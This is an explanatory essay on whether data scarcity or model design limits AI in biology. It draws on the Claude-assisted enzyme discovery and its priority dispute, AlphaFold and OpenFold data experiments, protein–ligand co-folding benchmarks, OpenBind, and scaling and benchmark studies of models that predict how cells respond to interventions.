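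Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude, working for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for an enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, a series of repeated DNA segments sat beside the gene. Anthropic says the work would have taken an expert weeks or months. The copies finished within a day, but they spent almost 20,000 hours on it between them, far more than the expert would have needed.

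Laboratory experiments by Anthropic's scientists then showed that the repeats are highly active when the virus infects a cell, but nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper.

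Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. He says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that they identified it in 2022 and named the molecules "jumbotrons", but had not published the work. The group had used Claude extensively, and he says Claude had access to his draft thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He suspects that Anthropic may have used this material but admits he has no proof. He thinks it more likely that the company's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered Claude towards them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reported his claim that the finding matched research his team had shared with Claude.

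Yoon and colleagues write that records of Claude's work show it reading the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. Complete records could help settle whether anyone steered Claude during the search, but they could not, on their own, show whether it had learned of the Copenhagen finding in training.

If Mestre is right, the episode is poor evidence that AI can find what people cannot. It would still be evidence that existing data contain things most biologists have missed, because the repeats were in the database whoever noticed them first. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The data did not show what the repeats were for, and biologists in the 1980s did not know what CRISPR was for either.

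### Data that AI generates

Listgarten (2024) argues in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT* that an AI system cannot make up for a shortage of data by generating more unless new information enters from somewhere. Jennifer Listgarten is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on biology. She quotes a colleague who dismisses a request he gets a few times a year, from doctors who have fewer than 2,000 MRI scans and hope an AI model can generate more to train on.

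Suppose a model learns from the blood pressures of 100 patients and then invents 10,000 more patients like them. If individual readings vary by about 10 units, the average of the original 100 has a typical error of 1 unit. Anyone who treated the invented patients as real would calculate an error of 0.1. But the invented patients' average would centre on the original average, so it would carry over any error in it.

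Information theory has a general version of this result, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, D a dataset and S the examples that a model generates from D. If S depends on W only through D, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The generated examples therefore cannot contain more information about the world than the dataset did. They may still make that information easier to use, and Listgarten expects AI to keep speeding up science partly for this reason.

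The data processing inequality does not limit what a model can learn if the generated data draw on a second source of information. For example, researchers can add rotated copies of known protein structures to a training set, which adds their own knowledge that rotation doesn't change a protein's structure. They can also use an outside test to discard bad examples, or train one model on the output of another that has learned from different data.

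Researchers can compute far more data where they know the equations. Listgarten mentions a dataset of 38 million calculations on 8,800 porous materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Researchers computed these examples from an approximate form of quantum mechanics, without making and measuring each material. By comparison, an open database of chemical reactions held 2.5 million examples. However, a model trained on simulations will learn the errors in their approximations, and accurate simulations can require a lot of computation, as they do in fusion. Nobody yet has a complete set of equations for simulating a whole human cell.

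## Protein structure: what AlphaFold needed

A single protein is much simpler than a cell, and physicists know the equations that govern its atoms. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds, and most chains fold into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein can do. A computer could in principle find the shape by simulating the forces between the atoms, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that this takes too much computing even for medium-sized proteins. Predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids had been an open problem for more than 50 years when AlphaFold 2, the program described in the paper, solved it for most proteins in 2020.

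AlphaFold learned from decades of protein structure measurements, which some people cite as evidence that data are the limit. Others think intelligence is the limit, because everyone had those measurements and only one team got AlphaFold's results from them.

### Structures and sequences

Biologists have collected protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since it opened with seven in 1971. To add one, a researcher typically has to purify the protein, then either crystallise it and fire X-rays at it or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope, which usually takes months or years. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures released up to the end of April 2018, when the archive had about 140,000 entries, many of them for the same proteins. The archive's American managers assume that an average structure would cost about $100,000 to reproduce, which would put those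 entries at around $14 billion. Even so, measured structures covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

AlphaFold also used protein sequences, which are far cheaper to obtain than structures because biologists can read them from DNA. One of its databases covered 2.2 billion sequences, some from microbes in soil and seawater. That is roughly 20,000 sequences for every distinct protein with a known structure. Most of the sequences had no known structure, but they contain indirect evidence about the proteins' shapes.

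### How mutations reveal which parts touch

When thousands of species share a protein, its sequence differs between them because mutations have accumulated since their common ancestor. Its shape has changed little, since a badly folded protein seldom works. For example, amino acids 10 and 80 might be far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein, where they attract each other because they have opposite charges. A mutation that reversed the charge at position 10 would make them repel each other and weaken the protein, but a second mutation that reversed the charge at position 80 would repair the damage. Most surviving species would therefore have opposite charges at the two positions, though which position is positive could vary.

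To find such pairs, a biologist writes the sequences in rows, with corresponding amino acids in the same column, and compares the columns. Suppose she has 1,000 sequences, and that each of the two positions is positive in half of them and negative in the other half. If the positions varied independently, each of the four combinations would appear about 250 times. Instead, she finds each of the two opposite-charge combinations 450 times and each of the two like-charge combinations 50 times. The mutual information measures how much one column tells her about the other:

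I = Σ p(a,b) × log₂[p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

= 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

Here p(a,b) is the share of sequences with charge a at position 10 and charge b at position 80. The result would be 0 if the columns were independent and 1 bit if either charge always determined the other.

With few sequences, many pairs of positions seem to vary together just by chance. A protein of 200 amino acids has 19,900 possible pairs. If each position had two equally common options, about 39 pairs would vary together perfectly by chance in ten unrelated sequences, and almost certainly none would in 30. Real sequences are messier, but Jumper and colleagues found a similar threshold for AlphaFold, whose accuracy dropped substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improved little beyond about 100. Close relatives add less information because they share mutations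 through recent ancestry, so researchers give near-duplicates less weight when counting sequences.

Two positions can also vary together without touching. If position 10 touches position 80 and 80 touches 150, then 10 and 150 will also tend to vary together. The biologist can check whether they still do so among sequences with the same amino acid at 80, and discard the pair if they don't. Observation can be enough here because touching has no direction. The same kind of check could not show which of three variables in a tumour drove the others.

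The touching pairs then restrict the protein's shape. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 from C, A and C can be at most 10 apart. Enough of these restrictions leave only a few possible shapes. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, already used correlated mutations, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* describes. In AlphaFold 2, Jumper's team built the geometry into the neural network, which repeatedly revises its estimate for each pair of amino acids using both amino acids' relations to a third.

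### A better method with the same archive

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict protein structure every two years. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how entrants receive protein sequences and predict the shapes while other groups determine them by experiment. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

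The other entrants could use the same structures, and several of them used the same database of 2.2 billion sequences. New structures do not explain AlphaFold 2's improvement on the first AlphaFold either, because its training structures all predated the 2018 contest. It could look up similar proteins in a 2020 copy of the archive, but this usually made little difference. This is good evidence that by 2018 the method was holding the field back.

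The team also used a second source of information, real sequences whose structures nobody had measured. They had a trained version of AlphaFold predict structures for about 350,000 of these, then trained a new version on the confident predictions together with the measured structures. This made the new version considerably more accurate.

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, tested how many structures AlphaFold 2 needed. They rebuilt it with code that anyone could train, matched its accuracy and then trained it on much smaller sets. They scored each version on nearly 200 other proteins, using a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby amino acids. They also removed whole types of fold from the training data to test whether the program could predict shapes it had not been trained on.

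| Training data | Number of protein chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | Just over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| A tenth of the fold types | About 6,400 | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of the fold types | About 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mostly proteins made of spirals | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Mostly proteins made of flat sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

The program scored almost as well when trained on 10,000 structures, less than 8 per cent of the total, as when trained on all of them. At $100,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion, compared with $14 billion for the full set. The variety of the chains mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 chains chosen at random gave a better result than training on 2,000 from a narrow range of folds.

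The first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest after training on more than 100,000 chains. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design is 100 times as data-efficient, because it scored 0.64 after training on only 1,000 chains. The factor is rough, since the two scores come from different sets of proteins. The comparison also covers only the early part of training. A fully trained OpenFold model reached about 0.90, and the briefly trained models had not learned the rarer structural elements. The experiments also don't show that DeepMind could have invented AlphaFold 2 with 1,000 structures, because its researchers had the whole archive when deciding which designs worked.

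Related sequences also helped the models trained on small samples. Every version received these sequences for each protein, and Ahdritz and colleagues stress that they already contain a great deal of structural information. Earlier programs had predicted some structures from correlated mutations in these sequences, without learning from any measured structures. A thousand examples may therefore be far too few in a field without a comparable second source of information.

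### Conditions that seldom hold elsewhere

Transformer makes the case for data by pointing out that there is no "Cancer Data Bank". AlphaFold had several advantages besides the size of the archive:

- Thousands of laboratories had deposited their results in a standard format, as the positions of atoms in space, so a program could learn from all of them together.
- The task had one clear target. A sequence went in and a shape came out, whereas a cancer treatment might be anything from a small molecule to a living cell.
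- CASP provided an independent test, and researchers could check a prediction against an experiment without waiting years to see what happened to patients.
- Evolution had left billions of related sequences that bore on the same question.
- Most of the proteins in the archive have one main shape, which different laboratories can measure and agree on.

AlphaFold does worse when some of these conditions aren't met. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, but the archive often records only one. Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 without the alternative shapes in the archive, then tested whether it could predict them. The 2026 review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that it predicted 57 per cent of them correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but consistently failed on proteins that switch folds. In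 *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used the retrained program to show that some of AlphaFold 2's earlier successes with such proteins had depended on examples in its training data. The archive also had few RNA structures, only 1,664 when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote.

### Fitting a drug into a protein

Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding in a pocket on a protein. Drug designers therefore want to know how a molecule fits in that pocket, which AlphaFold 2 was not built to predict. Newer programs, called co-folding methods, predict the structure of the protein and the molecule together. They learn from the same archive as AlphaFold 2 but lack an equivalent of its second source of data. A synthetic drug has no relatives in other species, so no correlated mutations show which of its atoms touch the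 protein.

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these programs: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, first appeared with a preprint in 2025. It consists of 2,600 complexes (proteins with molecules bound to them) released after September 2021, the cutoff for the programs' training data. For each complex, the team found the most similar one in the training data and scored the similarity from 0 to 100, based on how well the binding pockets matched and how much the two molecules overlapped in shape and chemistry. A prediction counted as a success if the molecule's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms of their measured positions and its contacts with the protein were accurate.

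All four programs did worse as the similarity fell. In *Co-Folding AI*, Apheris, a company that trains such models for drug makers, reads the published graph as showing success in only about 20 per cent of the least similar cases once common molecules are left out. The public version of the benchmark, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, has 76 complexes in that group, so the true rate could easily be 9 percentage points higher or lower.

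To test whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, Škrinjar's team ran a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics. They gave it the measured shape of each protein, with the pocket already in the right form. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, which suggests that the unfamiliar complexes were not much harder. The team also tried copying the molecule's position from the most similar known complex. On familiar cases this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3, as one would expect if AlphaFold 3 was largely recalling its training examples.

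Two findings seem to conflict over whether more data would help. The programs did somewhat better on molecules with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, which suggests that examples matter. But Boltz-2, a newer program, had over 25,000 more archive entries available for training than Boltz-1 and was no better at unfamiliar complexes, probably because the extra entries added little variety. The molecules in the benchmark all come from newly released complexes, yet about three-quarters of them score above 50 for similarity to the older data. The OpenFold experiments had already shown that a narrow range of examples is a poor substitute for a varied one. Škrinjar and colleagues think the field needs both more varied data and better designs.

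Co-folding has done better in other tests. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* used structures of a single viral enzyme solved after the programs' training data ended. AlphaFold 3 put the molecule in the right part of the pocket in 94 per cent of cases, against 83 per cent for conventional docking, and co-folding could place molecules unlike those in its training data. This is a real success, but only for new molecules in one well-studied pocket. According to eLife's review of the study, the programs also missed rare changes in the protein's shape, and docking was better at picking out which molecules bind.

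In a blind contest on another antiviral target, several entries that used co-folding succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. But *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* notes that a simple method based on the positions of related molecules reached about 70 per cent.

Developers of newer systems claim further improvements. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, found that two of them, PEARL and OpenFold3-preview, still struggled with unfamiliar complexes on Runs N' Poses, even by the figures in their developers' own technical reports. Isomorphic Labs' claim to have overtaken AlphaFold 3 also rests on the company's own figures.

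In September 2026, Apheris reported in *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* that further training on more than 20,000 private structures from drug companies had raised a model's share of high-quality predictions from 36 to 52 per cent. Apheris also said the model beat versions trained on any single company's structures. If the figures are right, a large set of measurements that most researchers cannot use substantially improves predictions. But the structures are private, so outsiders cannot check how closely the test cases resembled the training cases.

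### OpenBind

OpenBind, a British-led consortium, plans to measure protein–drug complexes and publish the results. It aims for more than 500,000 structures in five years, according to Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium*. Diamond, the national X-ray facility where the measurements take place, says this is twenty times as many as researchers have collected in the past 50 years. The University of Oxford, one of the partners, reports that the government has contributed £8 million.

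Mohammed AlQuraishi, who led the OpenFold work, is also involved in OpenBind. In Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026), he said of the Protein Data Bank that "the equivalent of such a dataset for protein-drug complexes does not yet exist". His earlier OpenFold paper argued that a better design can matter more than a larger dataset, but warned that this might not hold without evolutionary data.

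The first release, in May 2026, contained 925 binding observations for 699 compounds and measurements of how tightly 601 of those compounds bound (*OpenBind's First Public Release*, 2026). Diamond says the pipeline produced its first 800 measurements in seven months, work that used to take years. At the end of August, the consortium released a prediction model, OpenBind-0, and 717 new structures for testing such models (Colbert, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, 2026).

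The two releases add up to about 1,640 structures if none overlap, or a third of one per cent of the 500,000 target. To reach the target in five years, OpenBind would have to average more than 8,000 structures a month, about 60 times its rate in the first seven months. The consortium calls this a foundation phase and plans to speed up.

A second project, LIGAND-AI, will spend more than €60 million over five years testing which molecules bind to thousands of human proteins, according to Abcam (2026), a participating biotechnology company. The project is expected to produce billions of data points, mostly from screening experiments.

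OpenBind could test fairly directly whether data were the limit. Researchers could train an existing program on the new structures and an improved program on the old archive alone, then test both on proteins and molecules unlike any in either set. If the existing program with new data improved more, a shortage of measurements was the tighter limit. If it improved as little as Boltz-2 did, despite much more varied examples, program design would be the more likely problem. OpenBind plans blind challenges on newly measured complexes, which would suit this comparison if they include unfamiliar proteins as well as new molecules for familiar ones.

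## Predicting how cells respond: more cells, larger models or better measurements

Biologists have measured more than 100 million individual cells, hundreds of times the number of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Yet models trained on these measurements are still poor at predicting how a cell will respond when researchers alter it. Cells therefore offer the most direct test of the argument that scarce data limits AI. Researchers can vary the amount, variety and quality of the training data, or the size of the model, and check the predictions in a laboratory.

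### Counting the molecules in a cell

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA, but each uses only some of its genes at any time (Bunne and Regev, 2026). To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and usually then builds a protein from the RNA. The number of RNA copies therefore shows roughly how active the gene is.

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes at once in each cell. The laboratory breaks each cell open, tags its RNA molecules to avoid counting any twice, and reads their sequences. This produces a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) puts the total in public datasets at over 100 million cells.

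The counts are noisy because many methods detect well under half of the RNA molecules in a cell. If a cell contains ten copies of a gene's RNA and the method has a 20 per cent chance of detecting each, it will count two on average. But in about 11 per cent of such cells it will count none (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so the gene will look inactive.

Because the measurement kills the cell, nobody can measure the same cell before and after an intervention. *The cell as a token* points out that no two cells are exact replicates, so a biologist cannot substitute an identical cell and has to compare groups. She might use CRISPR to switch off a gene in a thousand cells, leave another thousand alone as controls, and compare the average activity of each gene in the two groups.

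A model must predict that difference for an experiment outside its training data, such as one involving a new gene, a new pair of genes or a new type of cell.

### Seven models against simple formulas

Many of the programs built to predict how cells respond are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. One of them, scGPT, was trained on data from 33 million human cells, according to *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing*. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. Three of the foundation models were not designed for the task, so the team adapted them.

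The first test used an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The team compared them with two formulas that used no data on pairs at all:

no change: ŷ = y₀

additive: ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y₀ is the average activity of each measured gene in the control cells, on a logarithmic scale, y_A and y_B are the averages after changing gene A or gene B alone, and ŷ is the prediction for changing both. If a gene's activity is 5 in the controls, 6 after changing A and 7 after changing B, the additive formula predicts 8.

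For each pair, the team calculated the overall error across the 1,000 most active genes:

error = √[Σ(ŷ − y)²]

where y is the measured activity. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive formula.

The additive formula cannot predict interactions between genes. Ahlmann-Eltze's team found 5,035 interactions in 124,000 readings (1,000 genes for each of 124 pairs), or about 4 per cent. This supports the reply that most combinations follow from simpler effects, at least for the pairs in this experiment. But a drug developer may care most about the exceptions, and none of the models found them better than the no-change formula did. That formula implies an interaction wherever the two separate effects don't sum to zero. The models rarely predicted that two genes would have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, and correct predictions of this kind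 were rarer still.

A second test asked for the effect of switching off a gene that was not in the training data. One baseline was simply b, the average result of all the interventions in the training set. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

where Y is the table of results, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each intervention. G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P describes each switched-off gene by ten numbers, and W, which the computer fits to the data, sets how they combine. No deep-learning model consistently beat either baseline.

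The team then took the gene descriptions from other sources, which gives better evidence on what kind of data matters. Descriptions that foundation models learned from large collections of mostly unperturbed cells were only slightly more useful than random numbers. Descriptions from experiments that switched genes off in another cell line gave the best predictions in the study. A simple model with data on interventions therefore did better than a complex one with millions of observations, as we would expect if the data argument is right.

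The study covered only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. To guard against misusing the models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to review the code. One model's developers sent a correction, but it made that model's results worse.

### A shared response to any intervention

An average of other experiments predicts a new one surprisingly well. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, traced this largely to systematic variation, differences from the control cells that appear whichever gene the biologist changes. In one large experiment, 46 per cent of the perturbed cells were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25 per cent of the controls. The researchers' explanation is that many of the interventions made the chromosomes unstable, and cells of this type respond by pausing their division.

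A model can score well by learning only this shared response. Suppose the response to each intervention is

response = shared part + part specific to the gene

and the two parts are uncorrelated. If the shared part accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, a model that predicts it every time will have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the true response. It would know nothing about any particular gene.

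To measure systematic variation, Viñas Torné's team calculated how closely the response to each intervention pointed in the same direction as the average response. Among ten datasets, systematic variation was high in two that developers often use for testing, because the biologists who produced them had chosen genes with related functions. Simple averages did about as well as three established programs, or better. When neither gene in a pair was in the training data, averaging scored 11 per cent higher than the best program.

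When the team instead scored only the part of the response specific to each gene, predicting the effects of new interventions was much harder than the usual scores suggest. Some models could still partly predict the effects for groups of genes that work together. The finding weakens developers' earlier claims of success, but it also means that losing to averages is weaker evidence against the models. If most of the score comes from a response that every intervention shares, the test can't distinguish well between a model that captures the effects of individual genes and one that doesn't.

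### How the choice of measure changes the result

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets, with 24 measures of success. When the team compared predicted and actual gene activity directly, most correlations were above 0.95. But most genes hardly respond to a typical intervention, so a prediction of no change would also correlate closely with the result. Indeed, the scores were highest for the interventions that had the least effect.

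The ranking changed when Li's team scored the difference from the control cells, or asked which genes had changed most. Interventions with large effects were then easier to predict than those with small effects. PerturbNet, a deep-learning method, best identified the affected genes, both for new single genes and for new pairs. The claim that deep learning adds nothing is therefore too strong, because biologists often care more about which genes respond than about the exact activity of every gene.

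No method reliably predicted responses in a new cell type, and accuracy tended to be lower for types less similar to those in the training data. The foundation models also made overly cautious predictions. Further training on a dataset moved scGPT's predictions towards that dataset's average.

### What a plateau can mean

In *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on more cells improves cell models, as it should if the models are short of data. Performance levelled off long before the training data reached the full collection of 22.2 million cells. The researchers trained 400 models and ran 6,400 experiments, testing the models before and after adapting them to particular tasks, such as identifying types of cell.

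Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale*, argue that the cells measured so far are too alike in context, meaning their biological setting, such as cell type or tissue. They write that simple formulas do as well as elaborate models within one context, so model size is not the limit, but that current models often fail across contexts. They call this a "causal transport problem", after the branch of statistics that studies when an effect found in one population also holds in another. For example, switching off a gene might kill cells that depend on it but do nothing to cells with a backup gene, and measuring another ten million cells of the first type would not reveal the backup.

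OpenFold's results support this view, since the variety of its protein chains mattered more than their number. But Dibaeinia and colleagues rely mainly on other people's comparisons and an analysis of one model on 22 million immune cells. A direct test would hold the number of cells and the model size fixed and change only the number of contexts.

Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, object that researchers who found plateaus had mostly added cells without enlarging the model to match. They varied the two independently, in 22 combinations of between 1.3 and 84 million parameters and between 38 and 362 million cells. Their program compresses each cell into eight code numbers and learns to predict the next code. They fitted its loss with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann's team had used for text:

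L = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of cells. The formula predicted the loss in four further runs to within 0.5 per cent, including one with a billion cells. The table shows what it gives for the smallest and largest models, including amounts of data far beyond those tested.

| Cells | Loss with 1.3 million parameters | Loss with 84 million parameters |
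|---|---|---|
| 38 million | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| 362 million | 3.18 | 2.96 |
| 3.6 billion | 3.14 | 2.92 |
| Infinitely many | 3.13 | 2.91 |

The small model's loss levels off near 3.13, while the large model reaches a lower loss with just 38 million cells. A researcher who had only the small model might wrongly conclude that no model could do better.

However, the table does not support Sharipov and colleagues' claim that a small model's loss flattens because the model lacks the capacity to use more data. In their formula, the data penalty does not depend on the model's size, so a larger model has a lower loss but gains no more from each extra cell. Going from 38 million to 362 million cells lowers the loss by 0.15 in both columns, and the gains from further cells shrink at the same rate. To show that small models benefit less from extra data, they would need a formula in which the two penalties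 interact.

The formula does show what each type of experiment can reveal. In the table below, E is the irreducible error, A/N^a is the error added by limited model size, and B/D^b is the error added by limited data.

| What the researchers vary | Where the loss levels off | What they cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | E + A/N^a | Whether a larger model would do better |
| Size of the model | E + B/D^b | Whether more cells would help |
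| Both, independently | E | Whether more varied cells or a new kind of measurement would help |

A study from February 2026, revised in June, varied only the model's size in its main experiment. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, hid 15 per cent of the gene readings in each cell and trained models to fill them in. With 200,000 cells and 512 genes, the error for a model with P parameters followed

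error = 1.444 + 2.153/P^0.266

from 533 parameters up to about 19 million. A model with 101 million did slightly worse than the one with 19 million. The floor of 1.444 may be noise that no model could remove, or it may partly reflect the small number of cells. Kendiukhov also tried datasets of 25,000 to 200,000 cells and found almost no difference. But every run had the same number of training steps, so the models went through the larger datasets fewer times, and Kendiukhov treats the result as inconclusive.

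The experiments by Sharipov and colleagues have a related weakness. Their models trained on most cells only once, so a run with more cells also trained for longer, and some of the gain may have come from the extra training. Language models can train on the same text about four times with little loss. If the same is true of cells, the models might have done nearly as well with fewer cells, each used several times.

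A lower loss also may not mean better predictions about interventions. Sharipov's team tracked the loss on unperturbed cells from a benchmark for such predictions. It fell sharply over the first few hundred training steps and then rose for the rest of the run, while the loss on the main collection kept falling. The researchers suspect that the model was adapting to a broad mix of tissues at the expense of the cell line in the benchmark. They accept that the variety of the data may be the main limit on predictions about interventions, even if model size and data quantity determine the training loss.

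### Deeper measurements or more cells

All of these studies looked at the number of cells but did not vary how well each cell was measured. In *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the measurements worse by deleting RNA counts at random from existing datasets. They then trained models on the remaining data and checked how much the models still learned.

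A model's loss is hard to compare between datasets with different amounts of noise. Gowri's team instead estimated how much information the model's internal summary of each cell contained about a fact the model had never been given, such as the age of the embryo the cell came from or the proteins on its surface. They expressed this as mutual information, I, in bits.

The results fitted the formula

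I = I_max − ½ log₂[(u + 1) / (u + 2^(−2 I_max))]

where I_max is the information a model could learn from noiseless measurements. For RNA data, u is the number of molecules counted per cell, divided by a constant for the particular model and task. With no molecules, u is 0 and so is I. When the count equals the constant, u is 1 and the model falls about half a bit short of its maximum. Each further doubling of the count adds less.

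A separate formula describes the effect of the number of cells, N:

I = I_∞ − (N/N_sat)^(−s)

Here I_∞ is the limit with infinitely many cells, N_sat is the number of cells that brings the model within one bit of that limit, and s sets how fast it improves. For most models and tasks, N_sat was below 10,000, far fewer cells than the datasets contained, so more cells of the same kind would have added little. Better measurements would have helped with some tasks, such as working out a cell's surface proteins or its surroundings, but the existing measurements were already good enough for estimating an embryo's age.

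Suppose a laboratory has the budget to count 400 million RNA molecules in total. It can spread them over many cells or measure fewer cells more thoroughly. Suppose a perfect dataset would give 3 bits, N_sat is 10,000 and s is 0.5. Assume also a noise constant of 4,000 molecules per cell, which is about what Gowri's team found for one model on the surface-protein task. The team did not combine the two formulas, so adding the losses from each is a simplification.

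| Cells | Molecules counted per cell | Bits lost to noise | Bits lost to having too few cells | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 1.12 | 0.16 | 1.72 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.01 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.19 |
| 50,000 | 8,000 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 2.27 |
| 25,000 | 16,000 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 2.21 |

A laboratory that had planned to measure 200,000 cells would do better to measure 50,000 cells four times as thoroughly. If the noise constant were 500 instead of 4,000, the original plan would be the best of the five. The deeper measurements might also be impossible, since a sequencing machine can't read RNA that the earlier steps failed to capture.

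The benefit of better measurements also depends on the model. Geneformer, a foundation model, was the most robust to noise, but without noise another program, scVI, learned 0.4 to 1.4 bits more. Someone who used only Geneformer might conclude that better measurements were not worth paying for, even though a different model could have used them.

The calculation concerns what a model can learn about individual cells. For estimating the average effect of an intervention, more cells would usually be the better choice. Random counting error in an average depends on the total number of molecules, so it is the same in every row of the table, but the error due to real differences between cells shrinks only with the number of cells.

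Measuring RNA in more cells or training a larger model on those measurements does not add information that RNA lacks. For example, a cell can switch a protein on or off chemically without changing the amount of RNA. The review *Virtual cells* notes that RNA measurements alone do not fully capture a cell's functional state.

### Larger collections of interventions

Data on unperturbed cells have helped so little that several groups now produce large amounts of data on perturbed ones. Bo Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who led the work on scGPT, has since built X-Cell, a model trained on almost 26 million perturbed cells from seven large experiments. In Tran's *From Data to Discovery*, Wang describes these data as probably the largest high-quality collection covering the whole genome. His team trained X-Cell in five sizes, from 83 million to 3.1 billion parameters, and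 the training loss fell steadily as the models grew. But they used the same data each time, so the result does not show what another 26 million cells would add.

The number of cells in a dataset is a poor guide to how many interventions it contains. Tahoe-100M has 100.6 million cells but only 379 drug treatments, by Li and colleagues' count, or about 265,000 cells per treatment. Another dataset in their comparison has 1.1 million cells and 1,772 interventions, or about 650 cells per intervention. But Tahoe-100M covers dozens of cell lines, so researchers can use it to compare how the same drug affects different cells. This provides some of the variety that Dibaeinia's group wants, although cancer cell lines in a dish are still very different from tissue in a patient.

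### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a public contest to test such models on unpublished experiments. For the 2025 contest, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 1,000 cells for each gene. Entrants received part of the results and had to predict the rest. According to the Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

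Arc used three scores. The first measured whether the predicted response for each gene was closer to the true response for that gene than to the responses for other genes. The second measured whether the model had picked the right set of affected genes. Arc reports significant improvements on both. The third was the average error across all genes, and on this almost every model did worse than a simple baseline.

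The team that won the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge, from the company BioMap Research, found that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines, so the team gave its model basic statistics from the training data, such as how often each gene responded. A regression method from 1970 led the contest for a time and finished 15th, according to its entrants (Turbine, *How did we get a regression model to the top*, 2025). An academic team's model that trained in minutes finished 14th (pablormier, *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*).

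Some of the improvement came from exploiting the scoring. A participating team showed that a model could raise its score for telling genes apart by exaggerating the size of every predicted response. Arc says the top teams still had to capture real biology to do well on the affected genes. It gave a separate prize, for the best average ranking across seven measures, to Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing. Altos had trained its model on about 7 million cells, including some from its own unpublished experiments.

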